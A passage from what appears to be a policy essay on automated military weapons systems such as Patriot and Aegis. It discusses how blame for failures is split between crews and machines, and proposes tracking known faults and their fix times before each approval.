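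Crews have taken only some of the blame for failures. Central Command disciplined nobody for the Patriot shootdowns, and the Navy replaced the Gettysburg's captain but also paid to correct faults in Aegis. Directive 3000.09's definition of a failure includes human error, poor interaction between people and machines, and faulty code, so it does not require a choice between crew and machine.

Ding's argument gives some support for faster development, since short cycles with real users reveal faults sooner. It gives much less support for cutting independent testers, who can record faults that both the developer and the buyer would prefer to deal with later. A practical compromise would be to require, before each approval, a list of known faults showing when users reported each one and when engineers corrected it. The approving officials would see how long the developer takes to fix faults, and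 the crew would learn which ones remain.
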